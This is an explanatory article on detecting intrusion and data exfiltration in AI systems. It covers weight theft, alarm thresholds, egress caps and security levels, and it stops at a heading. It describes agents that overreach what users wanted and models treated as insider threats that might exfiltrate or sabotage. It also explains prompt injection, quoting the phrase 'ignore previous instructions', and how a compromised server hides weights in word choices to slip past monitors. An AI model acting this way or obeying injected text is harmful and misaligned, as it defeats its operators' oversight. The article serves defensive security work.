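# Detecting unauthorised access and data leaks in AI systems

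## What is guarded in an AI system and how a leak shows itself

Companies that run AI systems monitor their networks, servers and models for intruders and for data being taken out without permission. Looking for intruders is called intrusion detection. Taking data out without permission is called exfiltration, and the tools that look for it are called exfiltration detection or data-loss prevention. Most of the methods come from ordinary computer security, but a few of the assets are held only by AI developers, and AI software can itself cause a leak.

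NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* separates the question of prevention, "How do we prevent X?", from the question of detection, "Did X happen?" Both concern a boundary, a line that data or control may cross only with permission. Examples include the edge of a data centre, the login on an account, and the wall of a sandbox, which is a closed environment where an operator can run software without giving it access to the rest of the system.

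### What can leak

| Asset | What it is | Boundary around it | How it gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds them can run it | Access controls on storage, the servers that run the model, the edge of the data centre | An intruder copies the file, or hides it piece by piece in the model's answers |
| Training data | The text, images and records used in training | Access controls on storage and on the training machines | Someone copies the files, or the model repeats passages from them |
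| Users' conversations | Prompts, uploaded documents and answers | The user's account and the server that processes the request | An intruder on the server reads them, or one user gains access to another's account |
| Credentials | Passwords and access keys | The permissions of the account or sandbox that holds them | A program prints a key into a log or sends it to an outside site |
| Abilities | What the model can do, as distinct from the file | The API, the interface through which outside programs send requests | A competitor collects answers in bulk and trains another model on them |

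Weights get the most attention because a thief who has them needs only hardware to run the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, a study by the research organisation RAND identified 38 distinct ways of attacking them. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the study. The trade publication SecurityWeek points out that an advanced attacker can copy the file without altering the original, so the owner may never learn of the theft. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI may sign, therefore commits its signatories to keep a registry of every device that stores unreleased weights and to raise an alert when anyone copies them to a device the company does not manage.

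A model's abilities can leak through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's owner never accesses the teacher's weights. Each API query is permitted, and only the purpose of collecting the outputs breaks the rules. The number of outputs needed can be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one.

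Developers also guard their methods, which are hard to fit into a table of files and boundaries. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways of attacking this know-how. It is held in source code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can be passed on in a few lines of code or a brief conversation. Network sensors can't detect a conversation held in person. The paper focuses mostly on limiting who knows what.

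### How a language model produces an answer

Several of these leaks pass through the inference server, the machine that holds the weights and produces the model's answers. A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of one. The server first processes the whole prompt in a single pass. It then produces the answer one token at a time, computing each token from the prompt and the tokens already produced.

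Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, divide the production of a token into two steps. The server first computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

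where *T*, the temperature, controls how strongly the server favours the leading candidates. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities come to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At a temperature of 0.5 the leader's share rises to 86.7%.

Then the server draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A number called the sampling seed fixes every draw. In one common method, the seed yields a number between 0 and 1 for each position in the answer, and the server adds up the probabilities in order until the total exceeds that number. If that number is 0.70, the first token's probability of 0.665 is too low, but adding the second token's probability brings the total to 0.910, so the server outputs the second token.

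Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can repeat this calculation and should get the same answer. In practice the match is not perfect, because different chips and software round their arithmetic slightly differently. This matters when two tokens are nearly tied. If the draw had been 0.6652 instead of 0.70, a discrepancy in the fourth decimal place would have been enough to change the token.

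### Agents and prompt injection

A model that only answers questions can leak data only through its answers. An agent, which is an AI model that acts through tools such as a shell (a command line), a browser or a database, can also leak data through each of those tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines agents as making plans and carrying out multi-step tasks with "little to no human oversight". If an agent can read a company's files and send email, a badly worded task may be enough to cause a leak, even without an intruder.

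An outsider can also steer an AI system through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the system reads, which it then follows as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may comply because it has no separate channel for commands. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts the next token.

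David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate this weakness, and advises them to judge the possible damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. If the agent holds credentials, that damage could be large. Filtering what the agent reads will not stop every attack, so there is also reason to monitor what it does.

### The parts of a monitor

A monitor is a chain of parts, and the first is a *sensor*, which registers events. For example, a small program on a machine might register that an AI agent there has opened a file of passwords that its task does not require. The US standards body NIST (2007) distinguishes sensors on individual machines from those that watch network traffic, wireless links or overall patterns of network flow. Security engineers also call the program on the machine an "agent", but it is unrelated to AI agents. According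 to a bulletin on the NIST guide, circulated on the Information Security News mailing list, such a program may watch running processes, system logs, configuration changes and file access.

The sensor writes the event to a *log*, with the time, the account and the file name. Later steps cannot recover anything the log omits. For systems built on language models, David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially the full input and output of the model along with its tool use and API calls. This is a demanding recommendation because such a log also contains users' conversations and must itself be guarded.

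A *detection rule or model* then checks each event. A rule is a fixed condition, for instance that only the backup service may open the password file. A detection model scores each event by how unusual or dangerous it looks. If an event breaks the rule or its score exceeds the threshold, the system raises an *alarm*. Large organisations feed alarms from many sources into one security information and event management (SIEM) system, which, according to LIMSWiki's *Intrusion detection system*, also filters out false alarms.

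The chain ends in a *human response*. Someone reads the alarm, finds out whether the agent had a reason to open the file and, if not, changes the passwords. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* commit to having detection tools on all networks and devices, and a security team that monitors the alerts and handles incidents.

### Five kinds of signature

Detection rules and models look for signatures, which are observable patterns that are more common during unauthorised access or a leak than in normal use. Many practitioners reserve the word for patterns of known attacks and call the rest anomalies. Signatures usually also occur in normal use. Because harmless events vastly outnumber real leaks, even a pattern that is rare in normal traffic can produce mostly false alarms.

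In **known-pattern detection**, an expert describes in advance what an attack looks like. Splunk, which sells software for searching logs, publishes one such rule, *Ollama Possible Model Exfiltration Data Leakage*. Ollama is a program for running models on your own computer. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but it has no login, so an owner who opens it to outside connections lets any visitor take models from it, as Detection.FYI's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* warns.

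Splunk describes its rule as a way to catch visitors who repeatedly query the addresses where Ollama gives out information about its models, such as their architecture, settings and system prompts (the operator's standing instructions). However, the search that implements the rule doesn't check which address a visitor queried, or how often. It reads the server log, discards every request that took 55 seconds or less, and groups the rest by source and address in 15-minute windows. The rule would therefore miss a burst of quick requests for model information, but a single slow answer to an ordinary question would trigger it. The severity grades are also uninformative, because a group counts as "high" if its average response time exceeds 50 seconds, and every group left after the 55-second filter meets that threshold.

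Splunk labels the rule experimental, ships it disabled and reports that the rule's automated tests are failing. It also lists harmless activities that may trigger an alarm, such as automated health checks and dashboards that poll a model's status, and leaves an empty filter at the end of the search where customers can enter their own exceptions. Customers have to filter out false alarms themselves because Splunk cannot know which machines on their network have good reason to query the server.

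Even a well-written pattern matches only what its author foresaw. David C makes this point about filters that block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker can rephrase in endless ways.

**Unusual volume.** A server that sends out several times its usual daily traffic may be sending a copy of the weights. A defender with a record of normal traffic can spot this without knowing the attacker's method. Rinberg and colleagues note that large, fast transfers are easier to detect than slow ones, but they also describe an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and has each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, each server would send 100 megabytes, which might not stand out.

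**Unusual behaviour.** This kind of signature concerns what an account or agent does, regardless of how much. An attacker using prompt injection to steer an agent will probably need several attempts to get the wording right, so David C suggests treating failed tool calls and API calls as an early sign. Agents working normally also make failed calls, because of a mistyped path or an expired password, so a monitor needs a baseline failure rate to judge whether a run of failures is suspicious.

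**Mismatch with a recomputed answer.** Because the seed fixes the random draws, an operator can run the same prompt on a second, trusted machine and compare the two answers token by token. If a server has hidden data in its choice of words, some of its tokens will differ from the correct ones. Rounding differences also cause mismatches. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports tests on four open models in which 41% to 87% of complete answers from untampered servers contained at least one mismatch. A mismatch alone is therefore almost useless as an alarm. It is more suspicious where the correct token scored well above the runner-up, because rounding rarely changes the choice there.

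**Contact with a decoy.** A decoy is a file, credential or record with no legitimate use, planted to raise an alarm when anyone touches it. NVIDIA describes a fake model file that a security engineer leaves in a private repository. When someone loads it, the file silently looks up a unique internet address, and the lookup alerts the engineer. Well-placed decoys cause few false alarms because nobody has an honest reason to touch them. However, they don't detect an intruder who takes only real files.

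### What makes AI systems different to defend

The size of the weights helps the defender. A terabyte takes time to move, and a limit on outbound traffic makes it take longer. The limit does little to protect a small secret such as a password, which fits in one line of text and can leave in any message.

A model's answers make leaks harder to stop. A company can block its payroll database from sending anything to the internet, but an inference server has to send text to strangers, and a provider may have to let hundreds of gigabytes of data in and out each day. The text also varies by design, so the operator has no list of permitted outputs to check it against. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a compromised server can output one to stand for a 0 and the other for a 1, and the sentence reads naturally either way. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that an operator can monitor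 this channel and limit its rate but cannot close it.

Finally, the intruder may be the operator's own model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists exfiltration and sabotage by models under insider threats, alongside the risk from employees, and prescribes sandboxes such as virtual machines to contain the models. Like an employee, an agent working inside a company already has an account, valid credentials and a reason to open files, so it can do much of the damage without crossing the network's outer boundary. A sensor at that boundary would register only the last step, when the data leaves.

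## Rare leaks, false alarms and where to set the threshold

An operator who sets a low alarm threshold catches more leaks but also flags more harmless work, such as an agent opening a password file it needs. The number of false alarms for each real one depends heavily on how rare leaks are, and people tend to underestimate this effect.

### Four rates

- The **detection rate**, *D*, is the share of real leaks that raise an alarm. The rest are misses.
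- The **false-positive rate**, *F*, is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm.
- The **base rate**, *p*, is the share of all monitored events that are leaks.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are real.

A vendor can estimate *D* and *F* in a test but can't promise a particular precision, because precision also depends on the base rate, which depends on the customer's network.

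Precision follows from the other three rates by Bayes' rule. Of all events, a fraction *pD* are leaks that raise an alarm, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*F* are harmless events that raise one. Therefore

precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose a company's AI agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day and 10 of those sessions leak data. A monitor with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would catch an average of 9.9 of the 10 leaks each day. It would also flag 1% of the 999,990 harmless sessions, producing about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real, although the vendor could truthfully advertise the monitor as 99% accurate.

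A perfect detection rate would add just a tenth of a real alarm per day. Lowering the false-positive rate does far more:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 9.9 | 91% |

Half the alarms are real when *pD* equals (1 − *p*)*F*, which here requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. With a good detector, the false-positive rate has to be roughly as low as the base rate to reach that point.

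Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), which he expanded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is to judge a positive result by the test's accuracy and ignore how rare the condition is. In Axelsson's example, a patient tests positive for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. The test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, yet the patient's chance of having the disease is only about 1%.

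Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would reach a precision of 66%, and one that caught only 70% would still reach 58%. He concluded that the false-positive rate, rather than the ability to recognise an attack, limits what an intrusion detector can do.

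He compared this requirement with published tests and found that the detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for known patterns came close to meeting the requirement, but he could not inspect the data behind the largest of those tests. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the problem persisted and that it was still unclear how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

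### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. If a single leak could ruin the company, reading 1,000 false alarms to catch it may be worthwhile. To set a threshold, the operator needs to weigh how bad a false alarm is against how bad a miss is.

Let *x* be the evidence from one session, for instance the files the agent opened and the amount of data it sent out. The evidence ratio, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, compares how often such evidence turns up in leaks and in harmless sessions:

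*R* = P(*x* | leak) / P(*x* | harmless)

Bayes' rule gives the odds that this session is a leak:

P(leak | *x*) / P(harmless | *x*) = *R* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Suppose a false alarm costs *C<sub>F</sub>*, a miss costs *C<sub>M</sub>*, and correct decisions cost nothing. Raising the alarm then has an expected cost of P(harmless | *x*) × *C<sub>F</sub>*, and staying silent has an expected cost of P(leak | *x*) × *C<sub>M</sub>*. The alarm is the cheaper choice when the odds of a leak exceed *C<sub>F</sub>* / *C<sub>M</sub>*. Substituting the expression for the odds gives the rule:

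raise an alarm when *R* > (1 − *p*) / *p* × *C<sub>F</sub>* / *C<sub>M</sub>*

With 10 leaks in a million sessions, (1 − *p*) / *p* is about 100,000. If a false alarm costs $50 of an analyst's time and a miss costs $25,000, the evidence has to be at least 200 times as common in leaks as in harmless sessions to justify an investigation. If a miss costs $5 million, the required ratio falls to 1, and the operator should investigate any session that looks even slightly more like a leak than normal work.

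Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, derive the same expression from a graph. They plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The slope of the curve is the increase in detection rate per unit increase in false-positive rate. The best threshold is the one at which that slope equals the right-hand side of the rule.

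In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), Ulvila and Gaffney analysed a case based on a 1998 test sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The test simulated a day of traffic at an Air Force base, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions. They assumed that a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. One detector would catch 60% of intrusions at its least sensitive setting, with a false-positive rate of 2 in 100,000, and 72% at its most sensitive, with a rate of 15 in 100,000. Over the day, the most sensitive setting would catch about five more intrusions and produce about 86 more false alarms. Since five misses are as bad as 2,500 false alarms, the most sensitive setting is much better, even though three-quarters of its alarms are false.

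This result is hard to reconcile with Axelsson's standard, under which most alarms should be real. Ulvila and Gaffney argue that nobody should judge a detector by its false alarm rate alone. They are right on cost grounds, but their calculation relies on someone investigating every alarm with the same care.

### When analysts' time sets the threshold

Large organisations usually send alarms to a security operations centre, a team that reads them and decides which to pursue. If the team has ten analysts working eight-hour shifts and each alarm takes 15 minutes, it can handle 320 alarms a day. At a million sessions a day, the false-positive rate must stay below about 0.03% for the team to read every alarm, even if the cost rule allows a higher rate. Above that limit, each extra alarm an analyst reads leaves another unread, and the unread one may be real.

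Cárdenas and colleagues describe how operators in this position give each false alarm more weight and raise the threshold. If the queue is still too long, they raise it again, and eventually the best setting on the curve is one that never triggers an alarm. At that point the organisation needs more analysts or a better detector.

Real queues can be far longer than 320 alarms. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, studies the nine-person security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose network monitor produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alarms a day. Even at the low end, nine people doing nothing else for eight hours would have about eleven seconds for each alarm. The team therefore lets software block some suspicious addresses without human review.

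The researchers sorted 14.4 million alarms from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. Only 1,114, or about 0.01%, came from successful attacks, and 1,101 of those came from a single break-in. Another 27% came from attacks that failed. At least 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, where the rule worked as intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as a security test the centre had ordered from an outside company. A more accurate sensor would not remove these alarms, because someone has to supply the monitor with information about which tests are planned and which machines are allowed to behave unusually. The causes of the remaining 24% are unknown, so the true share of real alarms could be somewhat higher.

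People also misjudge alarms. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), a field study, showed 12 employees of one security centre alarms from their own systems. They judged 83% of cases correctly but could seldom justify their decisions properly. If their error rate were the same for leaks and false alarms, a team facing 10 leaks and 10,000 false alarms would dismiss about two leaks and escalate about 1,700 harmless sessions.

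People also pay less attention when nearly every request is harmless, and a permission request approved by habit offers little protection. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default for permission before it ran a command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, though they were not working on their own projects and so had less reason to be careful than an engineer who was. Auto mode, which has a model check the agent's actions in the user's place and is now the default on several of the company's plans, blocked 89% of the same commands.

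Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. The retailer Target received alarms about its data breach and failed to act on them.

An operator can get more use from the same analysts by making false alarms less disruptive. When auto mode blocks a harmless command, the agent usually needs only one retry to find another way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI describes a monitor that pauses a long-running session and lets the user resume it if the alarm was false. Under the cost rule, if a false alarm does a tenth as much harm, the required evidence ratio also falls to a tenth. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a different approach,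 using waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents left few alarms for people to review. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months the company monitored tens of millions of sessions, and about 1,000 raised moderate-severity alarms that went to human reviewers. That is roughly seven a day, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is only partly reassuring, because a leak that both the monitor and employees missed would not appear in the comparison.

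### Many checks in one session

A false-positive rate means little without its unit. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and a monitor that checks each one has hundreds of chances to be wrong. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *k* checks is

1 − (1 − *F*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each check has a 1% false-positive rate, a session with 250 independent checks has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and at that rate 63% of such sessions would contain at least one wrongful block. To keep the figure at 1% of sessions, the rate per check would have to be about 0.004%.

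Checks in the same session are rarely independent. An agent doing unusual but legitimate work may trigger the same rule all afternoon. This doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it concentrates them in fewer sessions. An operator can group these alarms into one case, or use a sequential test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many checks are run.

Repeated checks also make detection more likely. A monitor with a 30% chance of detecting a leak at each check has a 97% chance of detecting it within ten independent checks.

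### Combining two detectors

Operators often run more than one detector and have to decide what to do when they disagree. If the detectors make their errors independently, the rates follow from multiplication:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm only if both agree | *D*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>2</sub> | *F*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub> |
| Alarm if either fires | 1 − (1 − *D*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *D*<sub>2</sub>) | 1 − (1 − *F*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *F*<sub>2</sub>) |

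Consider two detectors that err independently, each catching 90% of leaks and flagging 1% of harmless sessions. On a day with a million sessions and 10 leaks, either one alone would catch 9 leaks on average and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Requiring both to agree cuts the false alarms to about 100 but catches only 8.1 leaks. Accepting an alarm from either catches 9.9 leaks and raises about 19,900 false alarms.

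In this example, requiring the detectors to agree has the lower expected cost unless a miss costs more than about 11,000 times as much as a false alarm. In the Air Force case, where intrusions were more common and the detectors had far lower false-positive rates, Ulvila and Gaffney found it best to respond when either detector raised an alarm. Adding a second, independent detector of the same quality cut the expected cost by more than two-thirds, and even a clearly worse second detector cut it by almost half.

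These gains shrink when both detectors make the same mistakes. Auto mode first applies a quick filter that leans towards blocking. Anything the filter flags goes to a second stage, where the model reasons about the action before deciding. Auto mode therefore blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

| Share of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
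| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

False positives fell to about a twentieth of their previous level, while misses roughly tripled. The two stages receive the same input apart from the final instruction, so multiplying their separate error rates would not reliably estimate their combined error rates. Anthropic measured the whole system instead.

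### What a small or clean test can prove

The 17% miss rate in that table is based on only 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The miss rate also depends on which cases are tested. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher rate, partly because auto mode does not check some file edits.

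If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent harmless trials, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives approximately 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. They credited the formula to Hanley and applied it when *n* was above 30.

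A monitor that raises no false alarms in 10,000 harmless trials could still have a false alarm rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300 false alarms a day across a million daily sessions. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 harmless trials without a false alarm. Likewise, a monitor that catches all of 60 simulated leaks may still miss 5% of such leaks.

OpenAI's monitor raised no alarms of the highest severity in real use during those five months. If it covered 20 million independent sessions, the true rate of such alarms is probably below 1 in 6 million sessions. Agents may do things that deserve such an alarm more often than that, because the monitor could have missed some cases.

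### Attackers who adapt

All these calculations treat the detection rate as fixed, but an attacker who knows how the monitor works can change it. In the 1998 DARPA test, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that the detectors' designers had not seen. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that an attacker can also disguise an intrusion as normal activity, or send harmless traffic designed to set off alarms.

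The paper proposes rating a monitor by its performance against the worst attacker it is likely to face. If a share *β* of attacks can evade the monitor, the detection rate falls from *D* to *D*(1 − *β*). If the attacker can make a share *α* of harmless events raise an alarm, the false-positive rate rises from *F* to *α* + *F*(1 − *α*). In the earlier example, half the alarms were real for a monitor with 99% detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. If an attacker evaded that monitor 30% of the time and ran 1,000 harmless decoy sessions a day, it would raise about 7 real alarms and 1,010 false ones a day, and its precision would drop from 50% to 0.7%. The paper acknowledges that *α* and *β* are not easy to estimate before an attack.

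The usual reply is that attackers who want to look normal have to give up the fast, noisy methods that monitors catch best. The Illinois alarms fit this pattern. Of 11 successful attacks over four years, the network monitor missed four. It mostly caught intruders who went on to scan other machines or guess passwords, and it was ineffective when they took only a few credentials or meeting notes.

A thief has to copy a large file out slowly to avoid detection. If an alarm sounds whenever an account sends out more than a gigabyte a day, a thief using one account needs about 1,000 days to take a terabyte of model weights without triggering it. A second monitor with just a 1% chance of detecting the theft each day would have a 95% chance of catching it within 300 days, unless the thief has found a method it can never detect.

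## Limiting outbound traffic to slow the theft of model weights

The weights of a large model can take up terabytes, while a page of English text takes up about three kilobytes. A thief who copies out one terabyte sends as much data as about 330 million pages of answers. A company can therefore watch for outgoing traffic (egress) that its customers' requests do not explain, or cap the amount of data that can leave (an egress limit).

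### How long a theft takes

The basic calculation is a division:

time to steal = size of the weights ÷ outbound data rate the thief can use

Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and a cap limits the servers to sending out 1 TB a day. A thief who used the whole allowance would have the file in one day, but customers would get no answers and would complain long before the day ended. Using 10% of the allowance would take 10 days, and using 1% would take 100 days. The cap sets the shortest possible time for the theft, and the need to stay hidden usually makes it slower.

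Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, break the thief's data rate into parts. Their thief has broken into the server and can read the weights, but has no physical access and so cannot carry out a disk. The company checks that outgoing traffic has the format of ordinary answers. The thief therefore opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive. The theft then takes this many days:

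*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

Here *M* is the size of the weights, *c* the fraction of that size left after compression, *E* the data each account receives per day, *N* the number of fake accounts, and *s* the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The paper considers a 3.6 TB model, its size estimate for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4. It assumes the thief has up to 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and can hide data in up to 10% of each answer. At those upper limits, the thief could extract 600 MB a day and would need 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, to copy the uncompressed weights.

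### From a proposal to a working control

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed limiting uploads from inference servers to the minimum that customers need, and compressing the answers to lower that minimum. He reasoned that all the text a company's best model ever produces might take up about as much space as the model itself. If customers wanted much more text than that, the company would probably do better to spend the money on training a better model. The argument is weaker for small, cheap models, which send out far more data relative to their size.

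The same year, RAND (2024) suggested output limits for a company's own researchers. Under one option, researchers can run any code on the weights inside a closed environment, but its total output per year must stay below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights. At RAND's example rate of 400 KB an hour, removing a terabyte would take about 285 years. A looser version allows 1 GB a month for each of at most 50 accounts. An intruder who took over all 50 could remove a terabyte in 20 months.

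Some experts RAND interviewed thought limits on outbound traffic would be extremely useful and disrupt little work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

Anthropic adopted the idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on the bandwidth leaving the environments that hold the company's weights, and calls them more experimental than its other security measures. Anthropic's security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The company expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to finish stealing the weights before being detected. The security standard that these controls support does not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company.

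### Caps and alarms

A hard cap stops or delays outbound traffic once the total reaches a limit. It does not have to recognise an attack, so it also works against methods nobody has foreseen. However, it may hold back legitimate responses on a busy day. A volume alarm compares traffic with a forecast and alerts staff, or cuts the connection, when the difference is too large. It can catch a theft that stays well below the cap, but it also misses some thefts and raises false alarms.

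Suppose legitimate traffic averages 400 GB a day and peaks at 900 GB, so the operator sets a daily cap of 1,000 GB. On an average day, 600 GB of the cap goes unused, so a thief could take a terabyte in less than two days without delaying any customers. If the operator can forecast each day's traffic to within 50 GB and raises an alarm when traffic exceeds the forecast by more than that, the thief has to take less than about 50 GB a day and needs at least 20 days to take the terabyte.

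A cap can also allow for short peaks. The device adds to an allowance at a steady rate, up to a maximum, and subtracts every byte it sends. If the allowance grows by 500 GB a day and can hold at most 200 GB, no more than 700 GB can leave in any one day and 15,200 GB in any 30 days. Network engineers call this a token bucket, and its tokens are unrelated to a language model's tokens.

Engineers need an accurate account of legitimate traffic to set both the cap and the alarm. If they overlook a nightly backup that uses the same connection, the alarm sounds every night or the cap interrupts the backup. If they raise the limit to fit the backup, a thief can use the extra capacity during the day. Anthropic reports that introducing the controls required it to learn how data leaves its internal systems, which also improved its detection and response.

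Outbound traffic is easier to account for if every message leaving an inference server must match an incoming request. Rinberg and colleagues recommend this rule in their work on verifying answers. A compromised server could then send data out only in response to a request. Someone outside would have to keep sending requests, and the operator could investigate the accounts they used. The operator would still have to check the content of answers for hidden data.

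### Three speeds of theft

An uncapped connection of 100 gigabits per second can transfer a terabyte of weights in 80 seconds. A theft at that speed would be over before an analyst could respond to an alarm, so only a cap on outbound traffic or an automatic cut-off can help.

If the theft takes days or weeks, the monitor has more chances to detect it, and people have time to investigate. A lower cap on outbound traffic can therefore raise the detection rate even if the monitor stays the same.

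A theft that takes years may no longer give a commercial rival an advantage, because by then the company and its competitors will have better models. The delay offers less protection against misuse. Anthropic guards its weights partly because a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards, and a model that can help someone build a biological weapon can still do so after newer models come out.

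If a theft is slow, the weights may also change before it is finished. Brown and colleagues examined a defence in which the company regularly changes the numbers in the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen in different weeks no longer fit together. However, they also describe a way for the thief to convert the pieces back to a common form. In their experiments, this took little computation for a single layer of a small model but was much harder for the whole model.

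### RAND's security levels and the draft SL5 standard

How strict a limit needs to be depends partly on the attacker. RAND defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers a system can probably stop. Each level adds measures to those of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies |
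| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, such as output quotas |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on output rate enforced by hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

The move to hardware at SL4 matters because an intruder with administrator access could raise a limit set in software. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

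In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of requirements for the highest security level. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

In this design, the company's most sensitive network has no connection to outside networks. It contains "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas that hold every machine with direct access to the protected weights. Each enclave occupies a single site. Hardware caps how much data can pass from an enclave to the rest of the network, so the limit applies well before data could reach the internet. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media such as disks.

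To stay below the cap, a company can send a model's final answer without its reasoning text, or combine experimental results inside the enclave and send only the summary. The draft also calls for bandwidth accounting, monitoring for hidden data, and regular tests in which staff try to get data out. The hardware cap still limits the loss if all of these measures fail.

Limiting outbound traffic only works if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and call for other controls where it does not hold. Their draft does not yet set a limit, so a company cannot use it to judge whether its own cap is low enough. The design mainly suits companies that use their models for internal research, because a public service with millions of customers has to send out far more data.

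In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This was her own estimate, since the companies do not publish their levels.

### What compression does for each side

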